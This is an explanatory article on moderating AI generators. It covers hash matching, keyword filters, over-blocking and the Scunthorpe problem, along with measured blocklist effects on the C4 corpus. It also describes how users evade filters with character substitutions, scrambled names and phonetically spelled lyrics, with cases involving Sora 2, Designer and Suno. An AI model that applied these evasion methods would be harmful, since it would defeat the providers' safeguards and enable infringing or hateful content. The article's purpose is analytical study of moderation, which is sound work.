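# Moderating AI-generated content: why keyword filters fail and how users get around them

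## What changes when content is made on request

Content moderation means deciding what material an online service will carry and enforcing those decisions, for example by removing a post or suspending an account. Its methods developed on services that store what people upload, such as Facebook and YouTube. In the 2020s, companies also began to offer generators, which are AI models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request, or prompt. The rules for generators look much like those for social networks, but the methods transfer less well because most of them assume that the content already exists.

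*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) compares the earliest moderation software to a "find and replace" tool. Early moderation relied mainly on keyword filters and hash matching. A keyword filter blocks any text that contains a word or phrase from a list of forbidden terms, called a blocklist. Hash matching recognises a known item, or a near copy of it, by comparing short fingerprints. Services later began using classifiers, which are trained models that score how likely an item is to break a rule. More recently, they have used general-purpose language models, which are given the service's written policy along with the item.

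### Moderating a store of posts

Hash matching is the best example of what a moderator can do with items that already exist. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) describes two stages. First, somebody identifies an offending picture, and the service computes a hash, a short string of digits, from the file and stores it in a database. The service then hashes every new upload the same way and looks for a match. Nobody can rebuild the picture from a good hash, so organisations can share hashes of material that they could not legally share.

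The simplest kind of hash, a hard or cryptographic hash, changes completely when anything in the file changes. When Farid changes the first letter of the article's title from upper to lower case, a common hash function returns an unrelated string. Two different files therefore almost never share a hard hash, but changing one pixel is enough to prevent a match.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. One version that Farid works through shrinks the picture to a square, cuts it into a grid of 36 blocks, and records for each block how sharply the brightness changes inside it. Call the 36 numbers for the banned picture a₁ to a₃₆ and those for the new upload b₁ to b₃₆. The distance between the two pictures is

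d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₃₆ − b₃₆)²)

and the service declares a match when d falls below some threshold. A threshold close to zero catches only near-identical copies. A generous one catches heavily edited copies too, along with some pictures that merely happen to look similar.

Every automated check involves a similar trade-off between false positives, which are innocent items it blocks, and false negatives, which are violating items it lets through. Loosening the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Farid considers even one wrong match in 10,000 untenable on a platform with billions of daily uploads. At that rate, a billion daily uploads would yield up to 100,000 wrong matches a day.

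Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast of the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, according to Facebook. In the following 24 hours, the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video, 1.2 million of them at upload. Moderators could not have kept up if they had needed to judge each copy afresh.

The same leverage means that one mistake can remove many posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, examined such a mistake in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). A Meta reviewer had wrongly added a satirical drawing to a bank of banned images. Meta can set such banks to scan old posts as well as new uploads, and in this case it took down a post 16 months after a user in Colombia had published it. Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won, but the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the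 case.

A stored post is also visible to other people, who can report it, argue about it or explain a joke that the moderator missed. Platforms rely heavily on these responses.

### What generation takes away

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a birthday card on which a cartoon bear squirts a snowman with a water pistol. No database holds a fingerprint of the picture, because it has only just been made. Perceptual hashing does not help either. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the British communications regulator, points out that the technique measures how alike two images are and takes no account of what they depict. Two quite different drawings of the same bear would therefore not match.

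Matching is still useful for a narrower task, checking the files that users upload to generators, because some of them are known illegal images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes hash matching for known images and a classifier for those that nobody has catalogued yet.

Banning a generated picture achieves little either, since the next attempt produces a different one. Image generators typically start from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. *Stylebreeder* (2024), a study of images from nearly 100,000 users, notes that people get different pictures from the same prompt by changing the seed and other settings. *DiffusionDB* (2022), an early collection, contains 14 million images from 1.8 million different prompts, an average of nearly eight per prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people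 now make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools, or about 5,000 a second.

*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that generated content may have no audience, unless one counts the user as "an audience of one". That user asked for the content, so if it breaks a rule but is exactly what they wanted, nobody who has seen it has a reason to complain. Providers do not seem to expect many reports from users. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, found that only 5 of 14 tools explained how to report bad output in general.

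Human moderators also cannot step in before the user sees the content, because generators show their results at once. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that companies therefore rely heavily on automated checks, with no person reviewing content as it is generated. People do the work earlier, by labelling the examples that train the checks, or later, by reviewing accounts.

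### Why nobody can list the prompts

If the results are always new, perhaps the provider could list the forbidden requests instead. A short calculation shows the difficulty. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, estimate that an average 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, counting "run" and "running" as one. With a vocabulary of V words, the number of possible sequences of length n is V multiplied by itself n times:

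| Words in the prompt | Possible sequences with V = 42,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42,000 |
| 2 | about 1.8 billion |
| 3 | about 74 trillion |
| 5 | about 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 10 | about 1.7 × 10⁴⁶ |

This overstates the problem, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. Ordinary English is highly predictable and carries something like one bit of information per letter over long stretches, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each added letter. There are then about 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, plausible prompts of 100 letters, which is fewer than about 20 words. Working through them at 3 billion a week would take about eight billion billion years.

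Users repeat prompts far more often than the number of possible prompts would suggest. In *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) examined 5,864,047 prompts from the image-sharing site CivitAI and found that 2,747,380 were distinct. By their monthly counts, repeats made up 40 to 57% of submissions in each of the seven months they studied. A provider that stored and reused its past decisions would therefore save a lot of work.

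It would still encounter a lot of new material. The number of different prompts per month on CivitAI rose from 213,779 to 764,838 over the same period. Even web searches, which are usually shorter than image prompts, keep changing, and Google reports that 15% of the searches it sees each day are new. The requests that matter most to a moderator are probably over-represented among the new ones, because the obvious next step for a blocked user is to reword the request. Evasion means changing the form of a request or post so that a check misses it, while keeping its meaning.

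### What the provider gains

The provider of a generator also has advantages that a social network lacks. It sees the request, in which the user often says plainly what they want, while a social network receives a finished picture and has to guess its purpose. The provider can also change the model that makes the pictures, and it can usually block a picture before anyone sees it.

Live video can't be scanned in full before the user sees it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway, a company that makes video generators, handles this. Runway normally scans the prompt, generates the clip, and scans the clip before showing it. When the user watches the video as the model produces it, Runway scans frames during the stream and halts the stream if one looks bad. It then checks the complete video before the user can download or share it, since frames that look harmless one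 by one may be harmful together.

Checking every request in advance blocks some legitimate ones. The proportion of blocks that are mistaken depends on prevalence, the share of all content that breaks the rules. Suppose one request in a thousand breaks a rule, and a check catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 1,000 break a rule and the check stops 990 of them, but it also stops 9,990 innocent ones. About ten in every eleven blocks are therefore mistaken, even though most people would call the check 99% accurate. When violations are rare, it is hard to avoid over-blocking, which is the refusal of legitimate requests on a scale that users notice.

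Dai and colleagues asked several language models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9% across the models. Encyclopaedia text is usually innocuous, but a refusal is not necessarily a mistake, because the company behind each model writes its rules. The Chinese model DeepSeek, for example, often refused topics that are politically sensitive in China, which seems to be what its developer intended.

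### Four places for a check

*AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) sorts the moderation of AI generators by where it happens: inside the model, in a filter added to it, in restrictions on use, or at the site that hosts the model for download. For products that people use online, providers now do most of their moderation at four points: the prompt, the model, the output and distribution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards at each point, so the birthday card can serve as a test case.

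**A prompt check** moderates the request before anything is generated. In OpenAI's system, a language model first compares the request with the policy. A second model, trained to reason about safety rules, then examines all the text and images that go into the generator. A keyword filter that blocks "pistol" would stop the card here, which would be a false positive. A model that reads the whole sentence should recognize that the weapon is a toy. If the user uploads a photo of a friend to turn into the bear, the system checks the photo and the instruction together, because each can seem harmless alone but combine into a malicious edit.

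Some moderation happens while the model is being developed, long before the user types anything. OpenAI uses classifiers to filter its training data, reducing explicit material among other things. Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests. The prompt for the card doesn't specify what the water pistol looks like, so the model's tendencies determine whether it is bright plastic or looks more like a real gun.

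An output check moderates content after it is generated. It can catch problems that were not evident from the prompt, such as a bear with a realistic handgun. If the check flags the picture, the user never sees it.

OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts written to produce violations. For the more precise of its two new image models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in a violating picture that would have reached the user. Among sexual prompts, 89.1% ended in a block and 10.4% in a harmless picture. Among hateful prompts, 11.9% ended in a block and 87.7% in a harmless picture, so the generator itself seems to have made most of those requests harmless. The 1.09% is a poor guide to everyday use because ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts and automated labels can be wrong. The test also contained no innocent requests like the birthday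 card, so it did not measure false positives.

**Distribution.** The user downloads the card and sends it to a friend. It carries two marks of origin: signed metadata in the C2PA format, which records where the file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that metadata can disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or resizes the file. The watermark is there partly to survive such changes. When OpenAI's public verification tool finds neither mark, it gives no firm conclusion. A mark that survives shows only that a generator made the picture, not that the picture breaks a rule.

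If the friend posts the card on a social network, it is stored like any other post. The network can then compute a hash of the picture, strangers can report it, and a moderator who decides it breaks the rules can remove every copy on the site. Some products both generate content and host it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for example, describes a video app with its own feed and a report button.

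## How a keyword filter works and why its list is never complete

A keyword filter is a short program that nearly always works in four steps. It normalises the text, splits it into words, compares the words with a list, and acts on any match. Suppose a company wants its image generator to refuse requests for Pikachu, the yellow mouse from the Pokémon games, because it has no licence for the character. Its blocklist contains only "pikachu", and a user types "Draw PIKACHU, surfing!"

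Normalising converts different ways of writing the same text into one standard form. At a minimum, the filter changes capitals to lower case, so the list doesn't need separate entries for "Pikachu" and "PIKACHU". It then splits the text at spaces and punctuation, so "draw pikachu surfing" becomes "draw", "pikachu" and "surfing". This is easy in English, but Chinese has no spaces between words, so a Chinese filter has to estimate where each word ends or search the unsplit text.

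The strictest comparison is exact matching, in which a whole word must equal an entry. If the entry is "pikachu", the filter blocks that word but not "pikachus", so somebody has to add the plural. Substring matching looks for the entry anywhere in the text, including inside longer words, so it also catches the plural. Pattern matching replaces the fixed word with a template, such as one that accepts either "i" or "1" as the second character.

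When the filter finds a match, it can refuse the request or flag the text for a person or a slower check. Flagging suits words that are only sometimes a problem.

### Searching for every entry at once

A blocklist may have thousands of entries, and searching the text separately for each one would be slow. *Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a way to search for many words in a single pass, which made a library catalogue search program five to ten times faster. It is still a standard method.

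Their example has four keywords: "he", "she", "his" and "hers". The method first merges them into a tree in which words with the same opening letters share a branch, so the paths for "he" and "hers" are the same as far as the "e". Each point in the tree also has a fallback link, for use when the next letter doesn't fit. The link leads to the longest ending of the current letters that could begin another keyword. The search of the word "ushers" then goes as follows:

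1. The letter "u" begins no keyword, so the program stays at the root of the tree.
2. The letters "s", "h" and "e" lead down the branch for "she". The program reports "she" and also "he", which is the tail of the same word.
3. The letter "r" doesn't continue "she". The program follows the fallback link to "he", where "r" does fit, as the third letter of "hers".
4. The final "s" completes "hers".

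The program has found three keywords without rereading a letter. It took seven steps, one for each of the six letters and one for the fallback. A text of n letters always takes fewer than 2n steps, however long the keyword list is. Each letter takes the program at most one level deeper into the tree, and each fallback brings it up at least one level, so it can't fall back more often than it has gone down.

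### Twelve million ways to write Pikachu

The company's filter fails as soon as a user writes "p1kachu". The company can add that spelling to the list, but there are many more. Suppose a word has L letters, and the first has s₁ substitutes that readers would still recognise, the second has s₂, and so on. The number of spellings is

N = (1 + s₁) × (1 + s₂) × … × (1 + s_L)

where each 1 stands for the letter itself. With three substitutes per letter, "pikachu" has 4⁷ = 16,384 spellings. Users can also put separators between the letters. If each of the six gaps can hold a hyphen, a full stop or nothing, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to fill the gaps, and the total rises to 11,943,936. Letting users double any of the seven letters multiplies it by another 2⁷, to about 1.5 billion.

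A computer could store 12 million spellings of one name, but a list of 10,000 names of the same length would require about 119 billion. This count overstates the practical problem, because most of these spellings are hard to read and nobody would bother with them. But a user needs only one spelling that the filter misses and the generator still recognizes, and generators often recognize odd spellings because their training text contains many of them.

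If better normalisation changes every substitute back into its letter and deletes the separators, all 11.9 million spellings become "pikachu" and the list needs only one entry. But this works only for substitutes that somebody has thought to put in the conversion table. If the table lacks one of the three substitutes for each letter, the filter handles 3⁷ = 2,187 of the 16,384 spellings and misses the other 87%. Users can choose substitutes from the more than 100,000 characters in Unicode, the standard character set for computers, and many of those characters look alike.

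Some characters can stand for more than one letter. The digit 1 replaces an "i" in "p1kachu" and an "l" in "e1mo", so the filter has to try both. A text with ten such digits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings.

Each conversion also makes some innocent text look like an entry on the list. Here are four conversions, with a list that bans Woody from *Toy Story*, Elsa from *Frozen*, the clownfish Nemo, and Mater, the tow truck in *Cars*:

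| Conversion | Altered name it recognises | Innocent text it now blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Change capitals to lower case | WOODY | "woody shrubs" |
| Change digits to similar letters | 3lsa | "room 315A" |
| Delete spaces and punctuation | N-e-m-o | "one more time" |
| Reduce doubled letters to one | Maater | "no matter" |

Deleting spaces probably causes the most problems. It removes the boundaries between words, so the filter has to match substrings and finds "nemo" in "one more time". A narrower rule joins only runs of single letters. It turns "n e m o" into "nemo" and leaves "one more time" unchanged, but it misses the name if the user breaks it into longer pieces.

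Another option is to block any word that is one edit away from an entry, where an edit adds, drops or replaces a letter. For "pikachu", 383 strings of ordinary letters are one edit away, and hardly any of them mean anything, so the rule is fairly safe for that name. But shorter and more ordinary names are one edit away from real words. The same rule for "Mario" would also block "Maria" and "Marion".

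### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996, the internet provider AOL prevented people in Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, from opening accounts because its profanity filter matched an obscenity in the second to fifth letters of the town's name. This error has since been called the Scunthorpe problem. Aho and Corasick's example shows how easily it arises, since few readers would notice that "ushers" contains "hers". Similarly, a substring filter that bans "nemo" also blocks "sea anemone".

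Filters that replace words can garble text. In 2001, Yahoo! Mail introduced a security filter that changed "eval", a programming command, to "review". The filter ignored word boundaries, so it also changed "medieval" to "medireview".

Whole-word matching prevents all of these mistakes, but it doesn't help when the listed word also has an innocent meaning. In 2003, a new spam filter at the British House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which Members of Parliament were debating at the time. In 2018, Google hastily changed its shopping search to keep out weapons and also blocked glue guns and Guns N' Roses. In July 2011, amid rumours that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, Chinese search services blocked his surname, which is written with the character for "river", and so also blocked searches for the Yangtze.

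The usual fix is a second list of allowed words, such as "Scunthorpe" and "anemone". That list is never complete either, because people keep inventing names and the filter's owner usually learns of a mistake only when somebody complains. Some people change the name instead. In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium gave automatic filters as a main reason for renaming one of the gods in its Cthulhu products.

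### What a blocklist removed from C4

The best measurements of how often a keyword list goes wrong come from training data, where developers have run blocklists over hundreds of millions of documents. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that developers have used to train language models such as T5. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

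Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without that one step and compared the two versions:

| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million | about 8% |
| Tokens (roughly, words) | 198 billion | 156 billion | about 21% |

The blocklist removed a much larger share of the text than of the documents, so the pages it removed must have been long. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the pages that stayed. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If each word of an innocent text has a small chance p of matching the list, a text of n words has a probability of

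1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of containing at least one match. Take p to be one in 10,000. The filter then blocks 0.1% of innocent ten-word prompts, 4% of 400-word pages, 13% of 1,400-word pages and 63% of 10,000-word stories. Real matches cluster together more than this formula assumes, but the direction is right. A list that rarely causes trouble in a prompt check can therefore be useless as an output check on long texts.

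Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 100,000 of the documents the list had removed into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. This suggests that the filter often removed something other than pornography, though some of the remaining 69% may still be offensive, because the groups are broad and the list also targets hateful language.

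Among the identity terms the team tested, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. When the researchers read a sample of 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of this small sample was therefore the kind of material the list was meant to remove, but the filter also discarded pages about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

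The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a statistical model trained on tweets, which may be less reliable on web pages, but labelling errors alone probably don't explain a gap that large. One likely cause is that the list includes slurs that some groups have reclaimed, and a filter has no information about who is speaking.

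Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training data. Their case is strong for that purpose, because nobody appeals when a web page disappears from a corpus, and a model trained on the result is likely to handle some people's English badly. Developers have also tried filtering by web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose makers began this way. They excluded 4.6 million domains and scored the other addresses for suspicious words, giving more weight to the more serious ones. This scoring doesn't remove a page for one rude word in its text, though a harmless address can still happen to contain the letters of a suspicious word.

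### Banned words in image generators

Early image generators checked prompts against lists of banned words, which also blocked harmless requests. In February 2023, Midjourney was blocking "placenta", "fallopian tubes" and other terms for the reproductive system. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), the ban was a temporary measure to stop people from making shocking or gory images.

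Midjourney's list of banned words was inconsistent. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reports that Midjourney accepted "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope" but not "speculum". It also blocked a harmless prompt, a false positive, from Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst who wanted a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. Rockwell then found a false negative on the same subject when the British spelling of a blocked medical term got through. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Intercept that the company was testing smarter algorithms that "won't rely on 'banned words'".

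Microsoft's Bing Image Creator refused to draw "Julius Caesar petting a cat" or "Marcus Aurelius riding a unicorn". 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reports that "Caesar" and "Aurelius" worked on their own, as did Nero and Caligula. A list of exact phrases would block a full name but allow half of it in this way. However, a trained classifier could also have been responsible, since Microsoft didn't explain the mechanism and said only that the tool might block prompts that seem harmless and that it would make adjustments.

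### The case for lists

Providers have good reasons to keep using keyword filters despite these failures. The most obvious is that the filters need little computing power. Checking a 100-letter prompt with Aho and Corasick's method takes fewer than 200 steps. People make about 5,000 images a second with OpenAI's tools, and checking that many prompts of this length would take less than a million simple steps a second, which one ordinary processor can easily handle. A large language model, by contrast, typically needs billions of calculations to read a single word.

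Lists are also easy to audit. The same text always gets the same result, and anyone with access to the list can look up the entry that caused it. Midjourney's refusals even included the banned word, whereas those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 included only a notice that the request might break the rules. The C4 study was possible because the list was public and the filter was a separate step that researchers could leave out. Trained classifiers also have false positives, but their owners can't trace them to an entry in a list.

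The third advantage is that a keyword filter is quick to fix. In March 2024, after a Microsoft engineer complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about disturbing pictures from the company's Copilot image generator, Microsoft quickly blocked several of the prompts that produced them. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator after employee goes to FTC* (2024) lists "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" among the newly blocked phrases. Building a new classifier would have taken longer, because developers need to collect examples, train it and test it.

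The same episode shows the limits of such a repair. The blocked phrases are ordinary political slogans and a slang term for cannabis, so the block also affected people with legitimate uses for them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* notes that the tool also blocked "pro choce", a misspelling that drops a letter. The formula above counts only substitutes, so a list that also covered dropped letters would need even more spellings. Other problems remained after the block, including violent scenes of car crashes.

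Lists seem to work best for names, because names have few innocent meanings and a company can often decide in advance which ones to block. Midjourney began blocking images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election, according to GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics*. OpenAI also extended its list of names while preparing DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that in an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, under 2.6% of the images contained public figures. Some of those people appeared though nobody had asked for them by name, which no check on the prompt's words could prevent. OpenAI therefore combined the longer list with refusals by ChatGPT and a classifier that examined the finished image.

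### China's keyword standard

China has written keyword lists into a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology*, in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard covers services that generate text, images, audio and video for the public.

The most specific rules on keywords are in an appendix on how to assess a service. A provider's "keyword library" should have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider should update it at least once a week. The library should include at least 200 entries for each of eight risks, such as separatism and pornography, listed under the heading of socialist core values, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider can choose which risks the other 7,500 required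 entries cover.

Ten thousand entries is less than 0.1% of the 11.9 million spellings of "pikachu", so a library of that size can cover many subjects only if good normalisation handles the variant spellings. The number is also weaker than a legal minimum, because the appendix is labelled "for reference". Companies probably have reason to meet it anyway, since the standard supports the official registration and testing of generators. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the document, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

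The main text of the standard is worded more firmly and gives keywords a smaller role. Providers must filter all training data and can use keywords as one of several methods. They must also check what users type, using "keywords, classification models, and other means", and set rules for suspending people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. For models that run on a phone or another device, the standard requires providers to check the output using technologies such as keyword libraries, which they must update regularly when the device is online. A keyword list is especially suitable for these models because it is small and works offline.

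The appendix is also meant to limit over-blocking. It describes a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects that include Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. The assessor puts at least 300 of them to the model, which may refuse no more than 5%. A crude ban on words for ethnic groups would probably make a model fail the test. However, the test is part of the rules for the model, not the rules for checking what users type, so a provider might pass it while running a separate keyword filter that blocks far more.

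## Misspellings and sound-alike words

The billion or so spellings of "Pikachu" matter because many generators interpret at least some of them correctly.

Suppose a company blocks "mater", the name of the tow truck in *Cars*, and a user asks for "a rusty cartoon tow truck called Mator". An exact-match filter lets the request through because "mator" doesn't match "mater". Anyone who has seen the film would guess which truck the user means, and a good generator may well draw it.

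### How a generator reads a misspelled word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into subword tokens, which are common fragments of words. In one popular method, byte-pair encoding, developers start with single characters, find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and add it to the vocabulary as a new unit. They repeat this tens of thousands of times. In English, "t" and "h" merge early, and "th" and "e" soon afterwards. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several. "Mator" might become "m" and "ator", a fragment that also ends "senator" and "alligator".

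Older language models often had a fixed list of words and replaced anything outside it with the same placeholder, so they couldn't distinguish "mator" from any other unknown word. Subword tokens preserve that difference but don't supply the meaning. If "mater" is a single token and "mator" is split into "m" and "ator", the two spellings share no tokens, and the model has to learn the connection from its training text. Web text is full of typing errors and phonetic spellings. Where "mator" turns up, it probably appears near "tow truck" and "Lightning McQueen", as "Mater" does. A model that learns to predict words from their surroundings will tend to treat the two alike.

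Context helps with the remaining ambiguity. "Mator" is also one letter away from "motor". Spelling correctors have long handled such cases with the noisy-channel model:

P(intended word | typed word, context) ∝ P(intended word | context) × P(typed word | intended word)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely the word is in that place, and the second is how likely a person is to mistype it that way. Suppose the two slips are equally likely, and "motor" is 1,000 times as common as "Mater" in ordinary English. Without context, the probability that the user meant "Mater" is about 0.1%. In a request for a rusty cartoon tow truck, "Mater" might be 50 times as likely as "motor", which raises the probability to 98%. A neural network doesn't calculate this formula explicitly, but training it to predict text tends to make it use the same evidence.

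### A scrambled game title

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, in late September 2025. At first, users could make videos of copyrighted characters unless the owners objected, and they promptly made clips of, for example, Pikachu shoplifting. OpenAI then changed the rule to require the owners' permission first.

404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* describes a test of the new block. When the journalist asked for gameplay from *Animal Crossing*, a Nintendo game, Sora 2 refused and cited similarity to third-party content. The journalist then asked for the title screen and gameplay of a 2017 game, reversing the two words of the title and swapping two letters. Sora 2 produced what 404 Media calls an accurate recreation of *Animal Crossing: New Leaf*. The same approach worked less well for a real person. Sora 2 refused a request that named a well-known streamer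 but accepted one with a scrambled name and a short description. The man in the video looked similar to the streamer but not identical.

We would expect these results from a keyword filter, although the journalist didn't know how OpenAI was moderating Sora 2. Any output check must also have failed, since the copy reached the user. Besides the scrambled title, the model had "title screen" and "gameplay" as clues that the odd phrase was the name of a game, which leaves few candidates. The year was probably little help, because *New Leaf* first came out in 2012. The article gives no count of failed attempts, so it shows that the gap existed but not how often a scrambled name worked.

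Nobody can now repeat the test on the original product. According to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI closed Sora's website and app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other software use the model. The Information has since reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that OpenAI may bring Sora back.

### Do better models make the problem worse?

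An earlier experiment, in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the opposite. The researchers gave the names of 50 copyrighted characters to Playground v2.5, an open image model. About 30 of the characters appeared when the names were correct. When the researchers replaced one random letter in each name, only 8 appeared, and with three letters replaced, only 1 did. With three wrong letters, the pictures usually didn't show even the general subject, such as "a cartoon mouse". A score for whether the picture showed that subject fell from about 0.74 to 0.33.

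It is tempting to conclude that generators learned to read misspellings between 2024 and 2025, and that filters therefore fall further behind with each new model. But the two tests differ in almost everything:

| | He and colleagues | 404 Media |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Playground v2.5, for images | Sora 2, for video |
| Change to the name | Random letters replaced | Words reversed, two letters swapped |
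| Other clues in the prompt | None | The kind of thing the name refers to |
| Number of cases | 50 names | A few, chosen by hand |

Most of these differences made the task easier for Sora 2. Swapping letters keeps every letter of the name, while replacing letters destroys information. Seven of the 50 characters, including Elsa and Nemo, have four-letter names, so three replacements leave only one correct letter.

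In January 2024, sexual AI images of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. 404 Media traced one to Designer, Microsoft's image generator, and found that users had got around its filter by altering names and using indirect wording. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days, which also affected fans who only wanted news of her tour.

Designer used OpenAI's DALL·E 3, so at least one generator could apparently recognize altered names around the time Playground v2.5 could not. This suggests that the difference depends less on the year than on how well a system interprets altered spellings. Playground v2.5 relied on CLIP, a fairly small kind of model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP also splits words into subword tokens, so subword tokens alone are not enough for a model to recognize altered names. The comparison is rough, because Swift is more famous than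 most cartoon characters and the users chose alterations that worked.

Better comprehension can also improve the check. He and colleagues reproduce what appear to be DALL·E's instructions for rewriting prompts, which users had extracted from the system. The instructions tell a language model to alter requests for real people even when the user has misspelled the name. The text may not be exactly what OpenAI used, but it shows how a provider can use the ability to read misspellings to check prompts as well as to generate images. The inference therefore seems plausible for a fixed keyword list, which stays the same while the generator improves, but much weaker for a check that improves along with the generator.

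A fair test would switch off the filters and run the same misspelled names through several generations of models, with and without context. It would then run those names through the filters.

### Songs and their lyrics

Suno and Udio, two popular music generators, sing lyrics that users type. The lyrics filter checks spelling, but English has many ways to spell the same sound. If the lyrics contain "peek a chew", the listener hears "Pikachu", even if the model's training data never mentioned the character. An image generator has to work out what a misspelled word means, but a music generator only has to pronounce it, so a model's failure to understand misspellings gives music services little protection.

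The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, examined the AI music generator Suno in 2024. Its report, *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate*, found that Suno refused openly violent or hateful prompts but accepted some that used misspellings or coded language. In some songs, the singer pronounced slurs that users had disguised in the written lyrics. Users shared these methods on extremist forums. ADL collected examples rather than a sample, so the report doesn't show what share of songs broke the rules or how many attempts Suno stopped.

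ActiveFence's *The Dark Symphony* (2024) says that people promoting hate, terrorism and misinformation had been adopting music generators quickly since March of that year and sharing ways around the safeguards. Wiggers (2024), in *AI music generators allegedly used to create hateful songs*, adds that some had published guides for others. ActiveFence sells trust and safety services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its account agrees with ADL's.

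Jonathan Pieslak is more reserved in VOX-Pol's *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism*. He agrees that Suno should keep improving its filters but points out that it is not an "open" forum.

The clearest later evidence about spelling comes from a copyright test of Suno by Terrence O'Brien of The Verge. We Rave You's *Journalist exposes how easy it is to bypass Suno’s copyright safeguards* reported on the test in April 2026. According to heise online's *Suno*, another account of it, the service blocked the exact lyrics of protected songs but often accepted them after minor spelling changes. Some music by lesser-known artists passed unchanged. Suno apparently checked material when users uploaded it, but not when they exported the finished song.

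There is also evidence that people have continued to make hateful songs with Suno. Ynet's *AI videos and memes turn antisemitism into viral content for kids* describes a study by the monitoring group CyberWell of 300 AI-generated antisemitic items published between January 2025 and February 2026. CyberWell names Suno among the tools used, alongside video and image generators. These findings don't show whether the spelling problem that ADL found was still the cause.

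### Correcting the spelling

The obvious reply is to correct the spelling before checking the list. As with one-edit matching, this works less well for short names. Here is what happens to "mator" and to some innocent text when a filter bans "mater":

| Check | Does it stop "mator"? | Innocent text it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | "alma mater" |
| Match within one edit | Yes | "water", "later" |
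| Correct to the commonest similar word, then match | No, because it produces "motor" | "alma mater" |
| Match by sound, using Soundex | Yes | "mother", "matter" |

A corrector that uses context should do better than any of these. Some image services already use a language model to rewrite each prompt before generation. If it changes "mator" to "Mater", an ordinary keyword filter could catch the name in the rewritten prompt. This requires almost nothing extra, but it fails when the model replaces the name with a description.

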